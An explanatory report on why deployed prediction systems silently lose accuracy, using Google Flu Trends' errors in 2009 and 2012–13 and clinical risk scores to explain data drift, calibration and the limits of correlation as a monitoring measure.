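# Why deployed prediction systems silently degrade, and how monitoring can detect it

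## What silent degradation is and the terms needed to discuss it

Silent degradation is a loss of accuracy in a running prediction system without an error message or an obvious change in the output. The system still delivers predictions on time and in the right format. This can happen to any system that makes estimates from incoming data, from a hospital's risk score to a bank's fraud filter.

One well-documented case is Google Flu Trends, a public website that Google launched in 2008 to estimate the amount of flu in a country from Google searches. On 9 January 2013, its estimate for the United States implied that 8.9% of visits to the doctor were for flu-like illness, as Oremus (2013) reported in *Google Flu Trends Says We're Having the Worst Season on Record*. The latest official figure, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), was about 5.6%, but it was for a week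 that had begun on 23 December. A medical officer at CDC told Oremus that he would not be shocked if the higher number proved right, since his own models hinted that the season had not yet peaked. But *Google Disease Trends*, Google's own account of the season by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, gives the official figures for the two weeks around 9 January as 4.65% and 4.33%, so Google's estimate had been about double the true figure.

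Nothing had broken in the usual software engineering sense. Ordinary monitoring tracks how quickly a service replies, whether it is available and how often it returns an error. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources, point out that a system can pass all of these checks while its predictions get worse. A program can reject an impossible percentage such as −3 or 140, but it can detect that 8.9 is wrong only by comparing it with the true figure, which nobody had on 9 January. Google did check incoming searches with "spike detectors" that removed sudden jumps, but its engineers had built them for bursts of news interest lasting three to seven days, and the surge that winter lasted the whole season.

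Many teams monitor their models' predictions more closely than the outcomes that follow. In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, e-commerce and industry. Participants in six of the groups kept summary statistics on predictions, and participants in four kept them on observed outcomes. The sample is small, but the gap makes sense because predictions are available immediately, while outcomes come later, if at all.

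### How a prediction system is built, and why its accuracy can change

Engineers build a prediction system from past cases with recorded inputs, x, and outcomes, y. For a flu estimate, x might be the share of a week's searches that mention flu symptoms, and y the percentage of doctor visits that week for flu-like illness. Engineers choose a formula f and adjust the numbers inside it until f(x) is close to y across the past cases. They then freeze the formula, which stays the same until someone fits it again. Once the system is in service, a computer calculates f(x) for each new x, and someone reads the result or acts on it. Google refitted its flu model in 2009 and was still running that version in the winter of 2012–13. Copeland and colleagues explain that Google kept it because it had performed well in the seasons between.

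The formula is called the model. Naveed and colleagues use "system" to include the data sources, the code that prepares the inputs, the application that uses the predictions and the people who act on them. A fault in any of these can spoil a prediction even when the formula hasn't changed.

So can a change in the world outside. Write P(x) for how often each input turns up, and P(y|x) for how likely each outcome is once the input is known. If L(f(x), y) is the penalty for predicting f(x) when the truth is y, then

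average error = Σ P(x) · P(y|x) · L(f(x), y),

summed over all inputs and outcomes. The developers control f and nothing else in that expression. Freeze f, and the average error still moves whenever P(x) or P(y|x) moves.

A statement such as "this model is 90% accurate" is incomplete without a place and a date. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that populations and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time. One of its examples is a formula for predicting death among hospital patients with COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients across 16 countries. The results varied so much that the ratio of actual to predicted deaths in a new group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89. The formula might predict about four times as many deaths as occur in one hospital, and only about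 half as many as occur in another.

### Three ways the data can change

Suppose a clinic uses a model to estimate the probability that a patient has flu (y) from the patient's age and symptoms (x). *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of change that can degrade such a model's performance.

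Input drift is a change in P(x), the data the model receives. Statisticians call it covariate shift when P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a nearby children's practice closes and its patients move to the clinic. A feverish eight-year-old is as likely to have flu as before, but the clinic now sees many more of them. If the training data held few children, the formula probably fits them badly and the average error rises, but the drift does no harm if the formula fits them well.

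A change in P(y) is a change in how common the outcome is. The flu season is the obvious example. The illness looks the same in each patient who has it, so P(x|y) holds steady, but far more patients have it. The effect on a prediction can be large, as some invented numbers show. Say that 60% of patients with flu have both fever and cough, and that 5% of other patients do. In October, when 2% of patients have flu, the probability of flu given those symptoms is

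0.60 × 0.02 / (0.60 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.20.

In January, when 20% of patients have flu, the same calculation gives 75%, but a model not updated since October still reports a 20% chance of flu. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) describes the same problem with pneumonia, for a model that predicts reliably until flu season starts.

Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), the probability of an outcome given the inputs. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the example of a virus that mutates and begins to cause different symptoms. Concept drift can also affect a model that estimates flu cases from searches, when a season of alarming news leads healthy people to look up flu symptoms. A given number of searches then corresponds to fewer sick people than before, which is how Google's engineers explained their error in 2013.

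The October example shows that these categories overlap, since the change in P(y) also altered P(y|x). *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) warns of this overlap and notes that many writers use "concept drift" for any change. The distinction still matters in practice, because if only the frequency of flu has changed, someone who knows the new frequency can correct the output with the arithmetic above. That correction fails if the symptoms of flu have changed, and the model then needs new data.

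The difference between input drift and concept drift also matters for detection. Statistical tests can detect input drift from the inputs, which are available immediately. Concept drift may leave no trace in the inputs. Under the strict definition that Dolin and colleagues use, the input distribution P(x) does not change at all, so detecting concept drift requires data on outcomes.

### Scoring predictions against what happened

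Outcome data, which engineers call labels, record what actually happened after a prediction, and people use them to score the predictions. The clinic's labels might be laboratory results, and a lender's might be records of who repaid. Dolin and colleagues observe that labels are often delayed, costly or unavailable once a system is in service.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities or amounts and observed ones. If a model assigns a 10% risk to each of a thousand patients, about a hundred of them should go on to have the event. A model can lose calibration while still ranking people correctly. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE, which estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Its estimates were compared with the results of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted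 risk was 5.6% and actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, the prediction had risen to 7.6% and mortality had fallen to 2.8%, so the score predicted 2.7 times the actual mortality. Yet the c-statistic, the chance that a patient who died had received a higher score than one who survived, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so a team that tracked only the ranking would have missed the problem.

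Overfitting means fitting accidental patterns in past data that do not hold for new data. A search term that happens to peak every winter will match past flu seasons but fail the first time flu arrives in spring. An overfitted model can fail even if the world has not changed, because its accuracy on past data overstated how well it would predict new data.

A feedback loop is a process in which a model's predictions change behaviour, treatment or data, and those changes affect the data people later use to run, score or retrain the model. Suppose a model flags a patient as high-risk, a doctor intervenes and the patient recovers. The record now shows a high prediction and no event, as it would if the model had been wrong. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention. Publicity can also disturb the data. When the *New York Times* printed one of the search terms behind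 Google Flu Trends in 2008, Copeland and colleagues saw traffic on that term rise immediately.

### How the United States counts flu

Most people with flu never take a laboratory test, so health agencies count cases by their symptoms. Influenza-like illness (ILI) is a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or sore throat. The count also includes other infections that cause the same symptoms.

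ILINet is the CDC network that reports the weekly share of outpatient visits due to ILI. According to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*, about 4,000 health care providers report to it each week, and they recorded more than 124 million visits in the 2024–25 season. CDC weights each state's percentage by population. If ILI accounts for 6% of visits in a state of 10 million people and 2% in a state of 30 million, the combined figure is 3%, however many clinics report in each.

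These reports take time to collect. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, put the lag at one to two weeks. That delay was the reason for building a faster estimate from searches. The first published figure is also provisional, because some providers report late or correct earlier reports. For the week of 23 December 2012, CDC's figure was about 5.6% on 9 January and 6.07% in the table that Google's engineers later published.

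Until the 2021–22 season, the definition of ILI excluded patients whose symptoms had a known cause other than influenza. CDC then dropped that condition, but the documentation for CMU Delphi's *FluView (ILINet)*, a Carnegie Mellon University service that supplies the data to researchers, still has the old wording. For a forecasting model that uses past ILINet figures as inputs, the new definition is an upstream change. An upstream change is a change to a product, sensor, form or service that produces a model's inputs, made by people who may not know the model exists. Someone who relied on that documentation could see the percentages move and look for the cause in the virus rather than in the definition.

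Syndromic surveillance is faster because it tracks disease through early signs, such as the symptoms that emergency departments record when patients arrive, before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. Hospitals send health departments each patient's main complaint, diagnosis codes, location and some personal characteristics, but not their name, and health department staff look for unusual numbers. CDC's *About NSSP* reports that 85% of US emergency departments take part in the national programme, often sending data within 24 hours. From 2003 to 2013, the period Olson and colleagues studied, New York City had a system with a lag of about one day.

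### Why disease surveillance is a good case to learn from

The official ILINet figure for each week eventually arrives, so anyone can compare the estimate with it and measure the error, including its direction and how long it lasted. Olson and colleagues did this for ten flu seasons at national, regional and city level. Such evidence is scarce elsewhere. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

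ILINet's count is an imperfect measure of infections because it records doctor visits, and in a season when people are worried, some with mild symptoms may see a doctor when they would otherwise have stayed home. Olson and colleagues acknowledge this bias and put "ground truth" in quotation marks. Comparing Google's predictions with ILINet shows how far off they were about doctor visits for certain symptoms, which is what Google had set out to predict. The error in estimating infections may be different.

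The comparison between Flu Trends and other AI systems is weakest when the outcome is never observed. For example, a lender does not learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. In three of the seven focus groups that Leest and colleagues held, practitioners described systems whose actions hid the outcomes needed to check them. Flu Trends had much less of this problem because patients went to the doctor, and doctors reported the visits, regardless of Google's estimate.

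Flu Trends also produced a single percentage for each place, while a clinical model produces a separate prediction for every patient. The clinical model's average error can stay the same while its predictions get worse for one group and better for another, so a check copied directly from flu surveillance would miss the harm.

These terms are even harder to apply to language models. The flu formula always gave the same output for the same inputs, and that output was a number, so its error could be calculated by subtraction. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that current AI systems typically give varying outputs under the same conditions, and that evaluators often have no reliable reference for deciding whether an answer is correct. If a system summarizes a patient's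 notes, someone must decide what counts as y before anyone can measure the system's error.

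## How Google Flu Trends worked and how it failed

Google Flu Trends depended on people searching the web when they felt ill. If enough people did so, searches for certain words should rise and fall with the number of patients who see a doctor, and Google could count those searches within about a day. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) explains how a team from Google and the CDC turned this idea into a model.

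### The 2008 model, step by step

The team took the 50 million most common queries in the United States, on every subject, from Google's search logs for 2003 to 2008. They counted how often people in each state searched for each one every week. A query was an exact string of words, so "indications of flu" and "flu indications" had separate counts. The team then divided each count by the total number of searches in that state that week to get a "query fraction", because raw counts would rise as more people used Google. If 200 out of a million searches were for one query, its query fraction was 0.02%.

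Next, the team scored each query by how well it could reproduce the ILINet percentages on its own. CDC published these percentages for nine regions, with 128 usable weeks per region between September 2003 and March 2007. For each query and region, the team fitted a line to 96 of the weeks, used it to estimate the other 32, and calculated the correlation between those estimates and CDC's figures. They did this four times, holding out a different 32 weeks each time. Each query therefore had 36 correlations, four per region. The team applied a standard transformation to these correlations and averaged the results to get the query's score. They reported fitting 450 million models in total, one for each query in each region.

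The researchers decided how many of the top queries to keep by adding them together in order of rank and checking each total against held-out weeks. Accuracy was highest with 45 queries and dropped steeply after they added the 81st, "oscar nominations". All 45 concerned flu, its treatment or related illnesses, although the program had no information about what the words meant. Searches about high school basketball appeared lower in the top 100 because the basketball season coincides with the flu season. Some such coincidences are inevitable among 50 million candidate queries, which is why critics later suspected overfitting.

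The last step was the formula itself. Let Q be the combined query fraction of the 45 queries and P the percentage of doctor visits for ILI. The team fitted

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε,

where logit(P) is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), known as the log-odds, and ε is the error. Log-odds can take any value, so a straight line on this scale never produces a percentage below 0 or above 100. The team estimated β₀ and β₁ from 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions) and used the same two numbers everywhere in the country.

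Suppose, with invented values, that β₀ is 3.01 and β₁ is 1. If flu-related searches make up 0.1% of all searches, the formula estimates that 2.0% of doctor visits are for flu-like illness. If their share doubles to 0.2%, the estimate roughly doubles to 3.9%, whatever the reason for the extra searches.

The team had set aside data from 42 later weeks, from March 2007 to May 2008, for a final test. The model's estimates for those weeks had an average correlation of 0.97 with CDC's figures. During the 2007–08 winter, Google shared weekly estimates from preliminary versions of the model with CDC, one to two weeks ahead of the official reports.

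The team did all of this testing in ordinary flu seasons. CDC released no regional figures for weeks outside the season, so the team left those weeks out of the fitting and described the model's estimates for them as unvalidated. They also warned that in a pandemic, worried but healthy people might search for the same terms and inflate the estimate, and that even a recall of a popular cold remedy could cause a false alert.

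### The missed pandemic wave of 2009

The model's first large error was an underestimate. In spring 2009 a new strain of influenza, A(H1N1) or "swine flu", spread from Mexico to the United States, and Google's model largely missed it. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), another joint study by Google and CDC staff, compared the model with ILINet. The correlation between the two was 0.91 from 2003 until the pandemic but only 0.29 in the first wave (29 March to 2 August 2009). Over the whole pandemic period, to the end of December, the original model's estimates were too low by an average of 1.4 percentage points, more than five times the average error of the six previous seasons.

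Part of the explanation is which searches the model counted. By volume, 48% of them concerned complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia. These searches had risen and fallen with flu in past winters, but in 2009 people made fewer of them than the number of ILI visits would have implied. Cook and colleagues found that "symptoms of flu" continued to follow ILINet closely, while "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" gave estimates that were clearly too low, especially in the second wave that autumn.

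That cannot be the full explanation, because all but one of the categories of query produced underestimates. Cook and colleagues suggest that people may use different words when they fall ill in summer. They also suggest that people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic, which would raise ILINet's figure without any change in searching. Their data do not show how much each mattered. Searches for "swine flu" were popular, but the model did not include them because its selection method could only pick queries that had matched flu in earlier seasons.

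On 24 September 2009 Google replaced the model. The engineers kept the same basic method but added ILINet data from 29 March to 13 September 2009 to the older data and allowed less common queries into the pool. The new model used about 160 queries, up from about 40, and only 11 queries appeared in both. Complications and their symptoms now accounted for 17% of the query volume, and symptoms of flu itself for 69%.

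Cook and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between the new model and ILINet in the first wave. But the engineers had fitted the model to data from those weeks, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well it would have performed at the time. The autumn wave was a better test because most of it came after the launch, and the correlation for that wave was 0.99.

They also calculated what the old model would have produced that autumn. Its correlation with ILINet was 0.92, slightly higher than before the pandemic, but its typical error (the root mean square error) was 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 before. Cook and colleagues concluded that both models had performed well before and during the pandemic, apart from the old model's trouble in the first wave. For the old model, that conclusion is hard to support if performance is judged only by the size of the errors.

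They also wrote that Google would continue to update its models every year. The next revision of the US model came in August 2013 (Kandula and Shaman, 2019, *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*).

### Ten seasons of estimates against clinic reports

In the fullest comparison, Olson and colleagues separated the years Google had used to fit each model from the years in which the model ran live. They used two measures of prospective performance, which is a model's accuracy on data that did not exist when the model was fixed.

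The first measure was R², the share of the week-to-week variation in one series that a linear function of the other accounts for. With two series, R² is the square of their correlation, so a correlation of 0.95 gives an R² of about 0.90.

The second was the amount of illness above the normal level. Even without an epidemic, some patients have a fever and a cough, and their number varies with the season. Olson and colleagues estimated this seasonal baseline, subtracted it from the clinics' figure for each week and added up the differences. If the baseline is 2% and clinics report 5%, that week adds 3 percentage points. They did the same with Google's estimates and divided Google's total by the clinics' total, so a perfect system would score 1.

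| | United States | Mid-Atlantic | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| R², original model, fitting period | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| R², original model, live | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| R², updated model, fitting period | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| R², updated model, live | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Excess ratio, spring 2009 (original) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Excess ratio, autumn 2009 (updated) | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
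| Excess ratio, 2012–13 (updated) | 2.68 | 2.08 | 2.96 |

In spring 2009, the original model's estimates accounted for 3% of the excess illness that clinics reported across the country. In New York City, where the outbreak was more intense than any other that decade, influenza-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits in the peak week. The original model made no estimate for the city, and its highest estimate for New York State was 1.4%.

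In 2012–13 the updated model overestimated flu instead, putting the national excess at 2.68 times its true value. Google's weekly estimate peaked at 10.6%, while ILINet's peaked at 6.1%. The CDC assessed the season as moderately severe, but by Google's estimates it was by far the worst in over a decade.

New York is the only place where the updated model did better live than in the fitting period, probably because the fitting period included the spring 2009 outbreak. Even with hindsight, the model's estimates fell about 70% short of the city's excess illness that spring, and nothing so extreme happened there afterwards. The good live result masks the fact that the model placed the city's autumn 2009 wave three weeks too early.

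### Why a high correlation did not reveal the error

During the 2012–13 season, the system's worst winter, R² between Google's national estimates and ILINet was 0.90. Anyone who judged the system by that number would have thought it was working well.

The formula for correlation explains this. For two series x and y,

r = covariance(x, y) / (standard deviation of x × standard deviation of y).

Doubling every value of y doubles both the covariance and the standard deviation of y. These changes cancel, so r stays the same. Adding a constant to every value does not change r either. If the true percentages over four weeks are 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the estimates are 4, 6, 8 and 10, the correlation is exactly 1, although the estimates are too high by an average of 3.5 percentage points.

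The slope of the line relating the two series does show such an error. In 2012–13, Google's estimate rose 1.91 percentage points for each additional point of excess illness in ILINet, a slope of 1.91 where 1 would have been correct. In New York City in spring 2009, R² was 0.78 and the slope was 0.05, so Google's estimate rose and fell with the epidemic but by only a twentieth of the right amount.

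This also explains why the updated model's R² was at least 0.88 in each of its four live seasons but only 0.73 over the whole period. A separate line fits each season well, but the last season's slope was so much steeper that no single line fits all four well.

Correlation is also sensitive to which weeks are included. For the first pandemic wave, Olson and colleagues report a national R² of 0.91 for the original model, but Cook and colleagues found a correlation of 0.29, or an R² of about 0.08. Cook's team started four weeks earlier and left out the weeks of 27 April and 3 May because of the "tremendous media attention" at the time. Olson's team included those two weeks, when ILI visits jumped. One or two extreme points can dominate a correlation over so few weeks, so the treatment of those two weeks probably accounts for most of the gap.

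The season-long R² also did not reflect errors in timing. Copeland and colleagues explain that Google cared most about identifying the start and peak of a season, and treated the number of cases as secondary. By Olson's measure, Google's estimates put the start of the 2012–13 season eight weeks too early and its peak three weeks too late. From the week of 23 December to the week of 13 January, ILINet's figure fell from 6.07% to 4.52% while Google's rose from 7.90% to 10.56%, so an official who followed Google would have thought the epidemic was still growing after it had begun to recede.

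### A hundred overestimates in 108 weeks

Google Flu Trends' estimates had been too high for more than a year before the winter of 2012–13 drew attention to them. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that Google's national figure exceeded the CDC's in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. If errors were equally likely in either direction, it would have been higher in about 54.

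A count like this gives an overestimate of a tenth of a point the same weight as one of six points, so it shows a consistent bias but not whether the bias was large enough to matter. Google and its critics disagreed about whether it was, and both cited the first week of 2012, when CDC's figure was 1.74% and Google's was 2.86%. Copeland and colleagues describe the difference, 1.13 percentage points before rounding, as the largest national error between the launch and the 2012–13 season, while Lazer and colleagues describe it as an overestimate of 64.7%.

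Both are correct, because flu was scarce that January and a large proportional error amounted to only a few percentage points. The error in points matters more to someone deciding how many hospital beds to prepare. The proportional error is more useful for finding out when the model began to fail, because a model that reads 65% too high in a mild season will be off by many more points in a severe one.

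Google Flu Trends made much larger errors in 2012–13 than in the previous two seasons. Kandula and Shaman calculated squared errors for the country and its ten health regions, and taking square roots gives a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points in 2010–11, 0.6 in 2011–12 and 2.4 in 2012–13. They argue that Google Flu Trends has a worse reputation than it deserves, partly because earlier studies compared it with CDC's final figures. The first figures CDC released each week, which were all that anyone had at the time, also contained errors, though on average smaller ones than Google's.

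### The dispute over the cause

Google blamed the model's error in the 2012–13 season on heavy news coverage of the flu. Copeland and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis and published a chart comparing the volume of flu news with the model's error. eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches* quotes Google engineer Christian Stefansen as writing that in early 2013 the company "saw more flu-related searches in the U.S. than ever before". This confirms that searches surged, but not that news coverage caused the surge.

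Others had the same suspicion during the season. *Week 1 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season* (2013) notes that flu had led the national evening news and that Boston had declared a public health emergency. It finds that Google's figures were slightly higher than CDC's in most regions. After a correction, however, the change in this bias during the season was much smaller than first reported. The forecast dates from January, before Google's estimates peaked, so it is weak evidence against the news explanation.

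*Nowcasting economic and social data* (2014) supports Google's view using a different method. It uses the Bass model, which separates people who adopt a behaviour independently from people who follow others. The model attributed relatively more of the searching to social influence in four cases where searches had led to large overestimates of flu, all in developed countries, than in cases where the estimates were right. Four cases is a small sample, and the method infers people's motives only from the pattern of searches over time.

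There is better evidence that many flu searches are unrelated to being ill. For *Survey data and human computation for improved flu tracking* (2021), Wojcik, Bijral and colleagues surveyed 654 members of a panel who had agreed to let researchers track their browsing. Trained coders labelled which searches and page visits were likely to come from someone with symptoms and which were about news or research, such as "Spanish flu". In the 2014–15 season, 21% of respondents made at least one search or visit that suggested symptoms, and 14% made at least one for news or research. The researchers had deliberately recruited people who looked up flu, so these are not national rates, but news and research searches were clearly common. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* reports that flu searches spiked during the pandemic without a matching rise in CDC's ILI data.

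So news can inflate flu searches, but Lazer and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that it caused Google's error.

Their stronger argument is that the overestimates began about 67 weeks before the heavy news coverage, which started in early December 2012. At most eight weeks in the entire run were not overestimated, so the estimates were too high in at least 59 of those 67 weeks, and the later coverage cannot have caused those errors.

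They also argue that earlier flu scares had not led to similar errors. They say the news surely covered bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009 at least as heavily, yet the updated model's estimates for those periods were fairly accurate. Google's chart can't be used to check this argument, because its line for news coverage appears to start only in 2010, after both scares.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because Google fitted the updated model to data that included the bird flu scare and the first months of swine flu. The data ran from September 2003 to May 2008 and from March to September 2009. Queries that rose sharply with the news in those periods, while doctor visits did not, would have scored badly and been less likely to enter the model. Its accuracy there shows that the selection worked on those scares, but not that the model would stay accurate in a new one. Google's staff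 had also excluded two weeks of spring 2009 from their evaluation because of the media attention. The autumn of 2009 is a fairer test, since the updated model was running live during a pandemic, and it underestimated the excess illness by about a quarter.

Lazer and colleagues instead suspected changes to Google's search engine. Engineers constantly alter it to make it more useful, and an alteration that leads people to make more flu searches will raise the flu estimate even if no more people fall ill. The researchers pointed to two such changes.

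The first came in June 2011. *Organizing lists of related searches* (Provine, 2011) announced that Google would show links to related searches for many queries. Someone who looked up a general question about flu might then click through to a search for flu treatments, adding a second search to the count. The overestimates began two months later, which is consistent with this explanation. But the link to flu searches is an inference, because the announcement does not mention health. Its examples are Greek philosophers, Van Gogh's paintings and the cast of *Inception*.

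The second change is much more clearly connected with illness. *Improving health searches, because your health matters* (Zeiger, 2012) announced on 13 February 2012 that people who searched for a symptom would often see a list of possible conditions, which they could click to refine the search. The list might lead a person with a cough to search for flu. This feature could have contributed to the error of 2012–13, but it arrived six months after the run of overestimates began and six weeks after the 64.7% error.

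Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with Google's errors. Such features would encourage these searches, but healthy people might also make them after an alarming news report, so the pattern fits both explanations. Google also made many changes. *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024) cites a count of 86 changes that the company announced in June and July 2012 alone. With so many, it is easy to find one or two that precede an error. Google could have checked its logs to see how many flu searches came from clicks on suggested links. Copeland and colleagues report no such check, and outsiders could not do it because Google never published the search terms.

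The model's age also contributed to its errors, whatever had changed since it was fitted. *Some models are useful, but for how long?* concludes from a reanalysis that declining accuracy over time played a major role in the errors of 2011–12. Copeland and colleagues refitted the model by the same method on data from 2003 to 2012, and its estimate for the week of 13 January 2013 fell from 10.56% to 8.21%. CDC's figure was 4.52%, so refitting would have removed about two-fifths of that week's error.

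The remaining three-fifths are some evidence for the news explanation, because the refitted model was based partly on data from after both search changes and so could have adjusted to them in part, though only one season in nine came after the first change. The error's rapid growth is also evidence for it. Google's figure was 30% too high in the week of 23 December 2012 and 134% too high three weeks later. A search feature that had been in place for ten months should inflate the estimates by a fairly steady proportion, whereas news coverage can grow that quickly. However, the first figure is from Christmas week, and a single holiday week is an unreliable baseline.

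On balance, two separate errors explain the record better than one. Google Flu Trends' estimates had a moderate upward bias from August 2011. The cause is unknown; changes to the search engine are a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it directly. A second, much larger upward error added to this bias in the winter of 2012–13. News coverage is the best available explanation for the second error, but the evidence is circumstantial.

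### The end of the public estimates

Google released a revised model for the 2013–14 season that reduced the influence of surges in news coverage. The errors shrank, but Lazer and colleagues found that the estimates were still too high in 23 of the first 31 weeks, and the estimated peak was about 30% above CDC's. In October 2014, *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (Stefansen, 2014) announced another model, the first to use new CDC data during the season. Earlier models had used official data only for the initial fitting. Kandula and Shaman found that the new model was not a marked improvement, with errors in 2014–15 similar to those of several earlier seasons.

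It was also the last. On 20 August 2015, Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) that it was closing the public website and would instead give its search data to research groups at Columbia University, Boston Children's Hospital and the CDC so that they could build their own models. Google gave no reason for the closure. It left the past estimates online, and Kandula and Shaman later used them for their reappraisal.

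## How news coverage and changed habits distort disease counts

Critics measured the errors of Google Flu Trends against visits to clinics and emergency departments, but those counts also depend on behaviour. *The Effectiveness of U.S. Public Health Surveillance Systems for Situational Awareness* (Stoto, 2012) describes surveillance data as the result of a series of decisions. Patients decide whether to seek care, doctors decide whether to order a test, and officials decide which cases they want reported. News coverage can influence all of these decisions.

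### From infections to a reported count

The number of cases that reach a health department is roughly

count = infections × s × c × r,

where s is the chance that an infected person develops symptoms, c is the chance that someone with symptoms seeks care, and r is the chance that the visit is recorded as a case.

In *The Ratio of Emergency Department Visits for ILI to Seroprevalence*, Hopkins, Kite-Powell and colleagues (2014) estimated the product of these three chances for the 2009 swine flu pandemic in four Florida counties. They compared the number of people whose blood showed signs of infection with the number of extra emergency department visits for influenza-like illness (ILI), and found about 44 infections per visit. There were 19.7 infections per visit among children under five and 143.8 among people over 64, so a thousand infections would produce about 51 visits in the younger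 group but only about seven in the older one.

The count can double while infections stay the same, as these invented numbers show:

| | Quiet week | Week of heavy news |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| People with symptoms | 60,000 (60%) | 60,000 (60%) |
| People who seek care | 24,000 (40%) | 36,000 (60%) |
| Recorded cases | 12,000 (50%) | 24,000 (67%) |

Neither c nor r has doubled. One rose by half and the other by a third, and together they double the count.

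Counts of influenza-like illness (ILI) include other infections with the same symptoms, and worried people with those infections also go to the doctor. ILINet publishes ILI as a percentage of visits, so its figure also depends on how many people see a doctor for other reasons. If 50 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have ILI, the clinic reports 5%. If 400 of the other patients stay home the next week, it reports 8.3%, even though it still has 50 ILI patients.

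### Worried patients in the spring of 2009

In late April 2009, news of swine flu reached most of the United States before the virus did. *Should we fear “flu fear” itself?* (McDonnell and colleagues, 2011) compared visits to 18 hospital emergency departments in an ordinary week, a "Fear Week", when people were searching for information about swine flu but few had it, and a later "Flu Week", when the disease was spreading. The departments had 7,209 visits in the ordinary week, 7,712 in Fear Week and 7,687 in Flu Week, so worry alone raised the total by about as much as the epidemic did.

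The patients' ages did distinguish Fear Week from Flu Week. In Fear Week, visits rose 19.7% among children but only 1% among adults, compared with 10.6% and 4.8% in Flu Week. Stoto adds that the share of children the hospitals admitted fell from 23.2% to 17.6% in Fear Week, as one would expect if parents were bringing in children who were less ill.

New York City had a real swine flu outbreak in 2009, which began at a high school in Queens, but the first surge in emergency visits was out of proportion to it. Children's visits for flu-like symptoms reached a first peak in late April. Yet *Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 Surveillance for Severe Illness and Response* (Balter, Gupta and colleagues, 2010) reports only 15 hospital patients with confirmed or probable swine flu from 24 April to 7 May, and minimal evidence of spread in the wider community. Confirmed admissions did not peak until 26 May.

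New York's clinics showed a slower and smaller rise than its emergency departments. *Syndromic Surveillance during Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 Outbreak, New York, New York, USA* (Plagianos, Wu and colleagues, 2011) compared 50 emergency departments with 58 clinics and primary care practices. In the first phase, the median time to a significant increase in influenza-like illness was 4 days for emergency departments and 12 for clinics, although the two had moved together in earlier flu seasons. Different case definitions may explain part of the gap. Emergency departments counted any patient whose stated complaint mentioned flu, while clinics also required a fever. A worried patient who said "flu" but had no fever could therefore count as a case only in the emergency department data.

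People made the extra visits partly out of fear and partly because others sent them. CIDRAP News (2009), an infectious disease news service, reported on 8 May that workplaces, schools and busy family doctors were sending people to emergency rooms for tests.

The figures for the following weeks are larger but harder to interpret. From 15 May to 15 June, 44,678 patients came to the city's emergency rooms, compared with 4,267 a year earlier, according to the New York City Health Department's *Containing Epidemics*. These figures must count only patients with flu-like complaints, since the 50 departments that Plagianos and colleagues studied saw about 12,000 people a day in all. The Health Department concluded that the fear was worse than the flu, noting that hospitals admitted only 40 to 50 people a day. But most people with flu never need a hospital bed, and the virus was spreading widely by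 then. Both illness and worry drove the surge, but admissions alone are not enough to tell how much was due to each.

Worry does not always increase emergency department visits. *Impact of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza on Emergency Department Visits*, a study of Ontario, found no apparent excess use during the pandemic. However, doctors diagnosed flu in a larger share of the visits it caused than in ordinary seasons (a higher r in the formula), perhaps because they were more alert to it.

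### Patients who stay away or go elsewhere

Habits altered counts in two other ways in Taiwan during the Lunar New Year holiday in early 2010, when ILI rose in both emergency rooms and outpatient clinics. *Nationwide Surveillance of Influenza during the Pandemic (2009–10) and Post-Pandemic (2010–11) Periods* attributes the emergency room rise to the closure of most private clinics, whose flu patients went to hospitals instead. People with chronic diseases stayed away from the outpatient clinics that remained open, so flu patients made up a larger share of the patients there.

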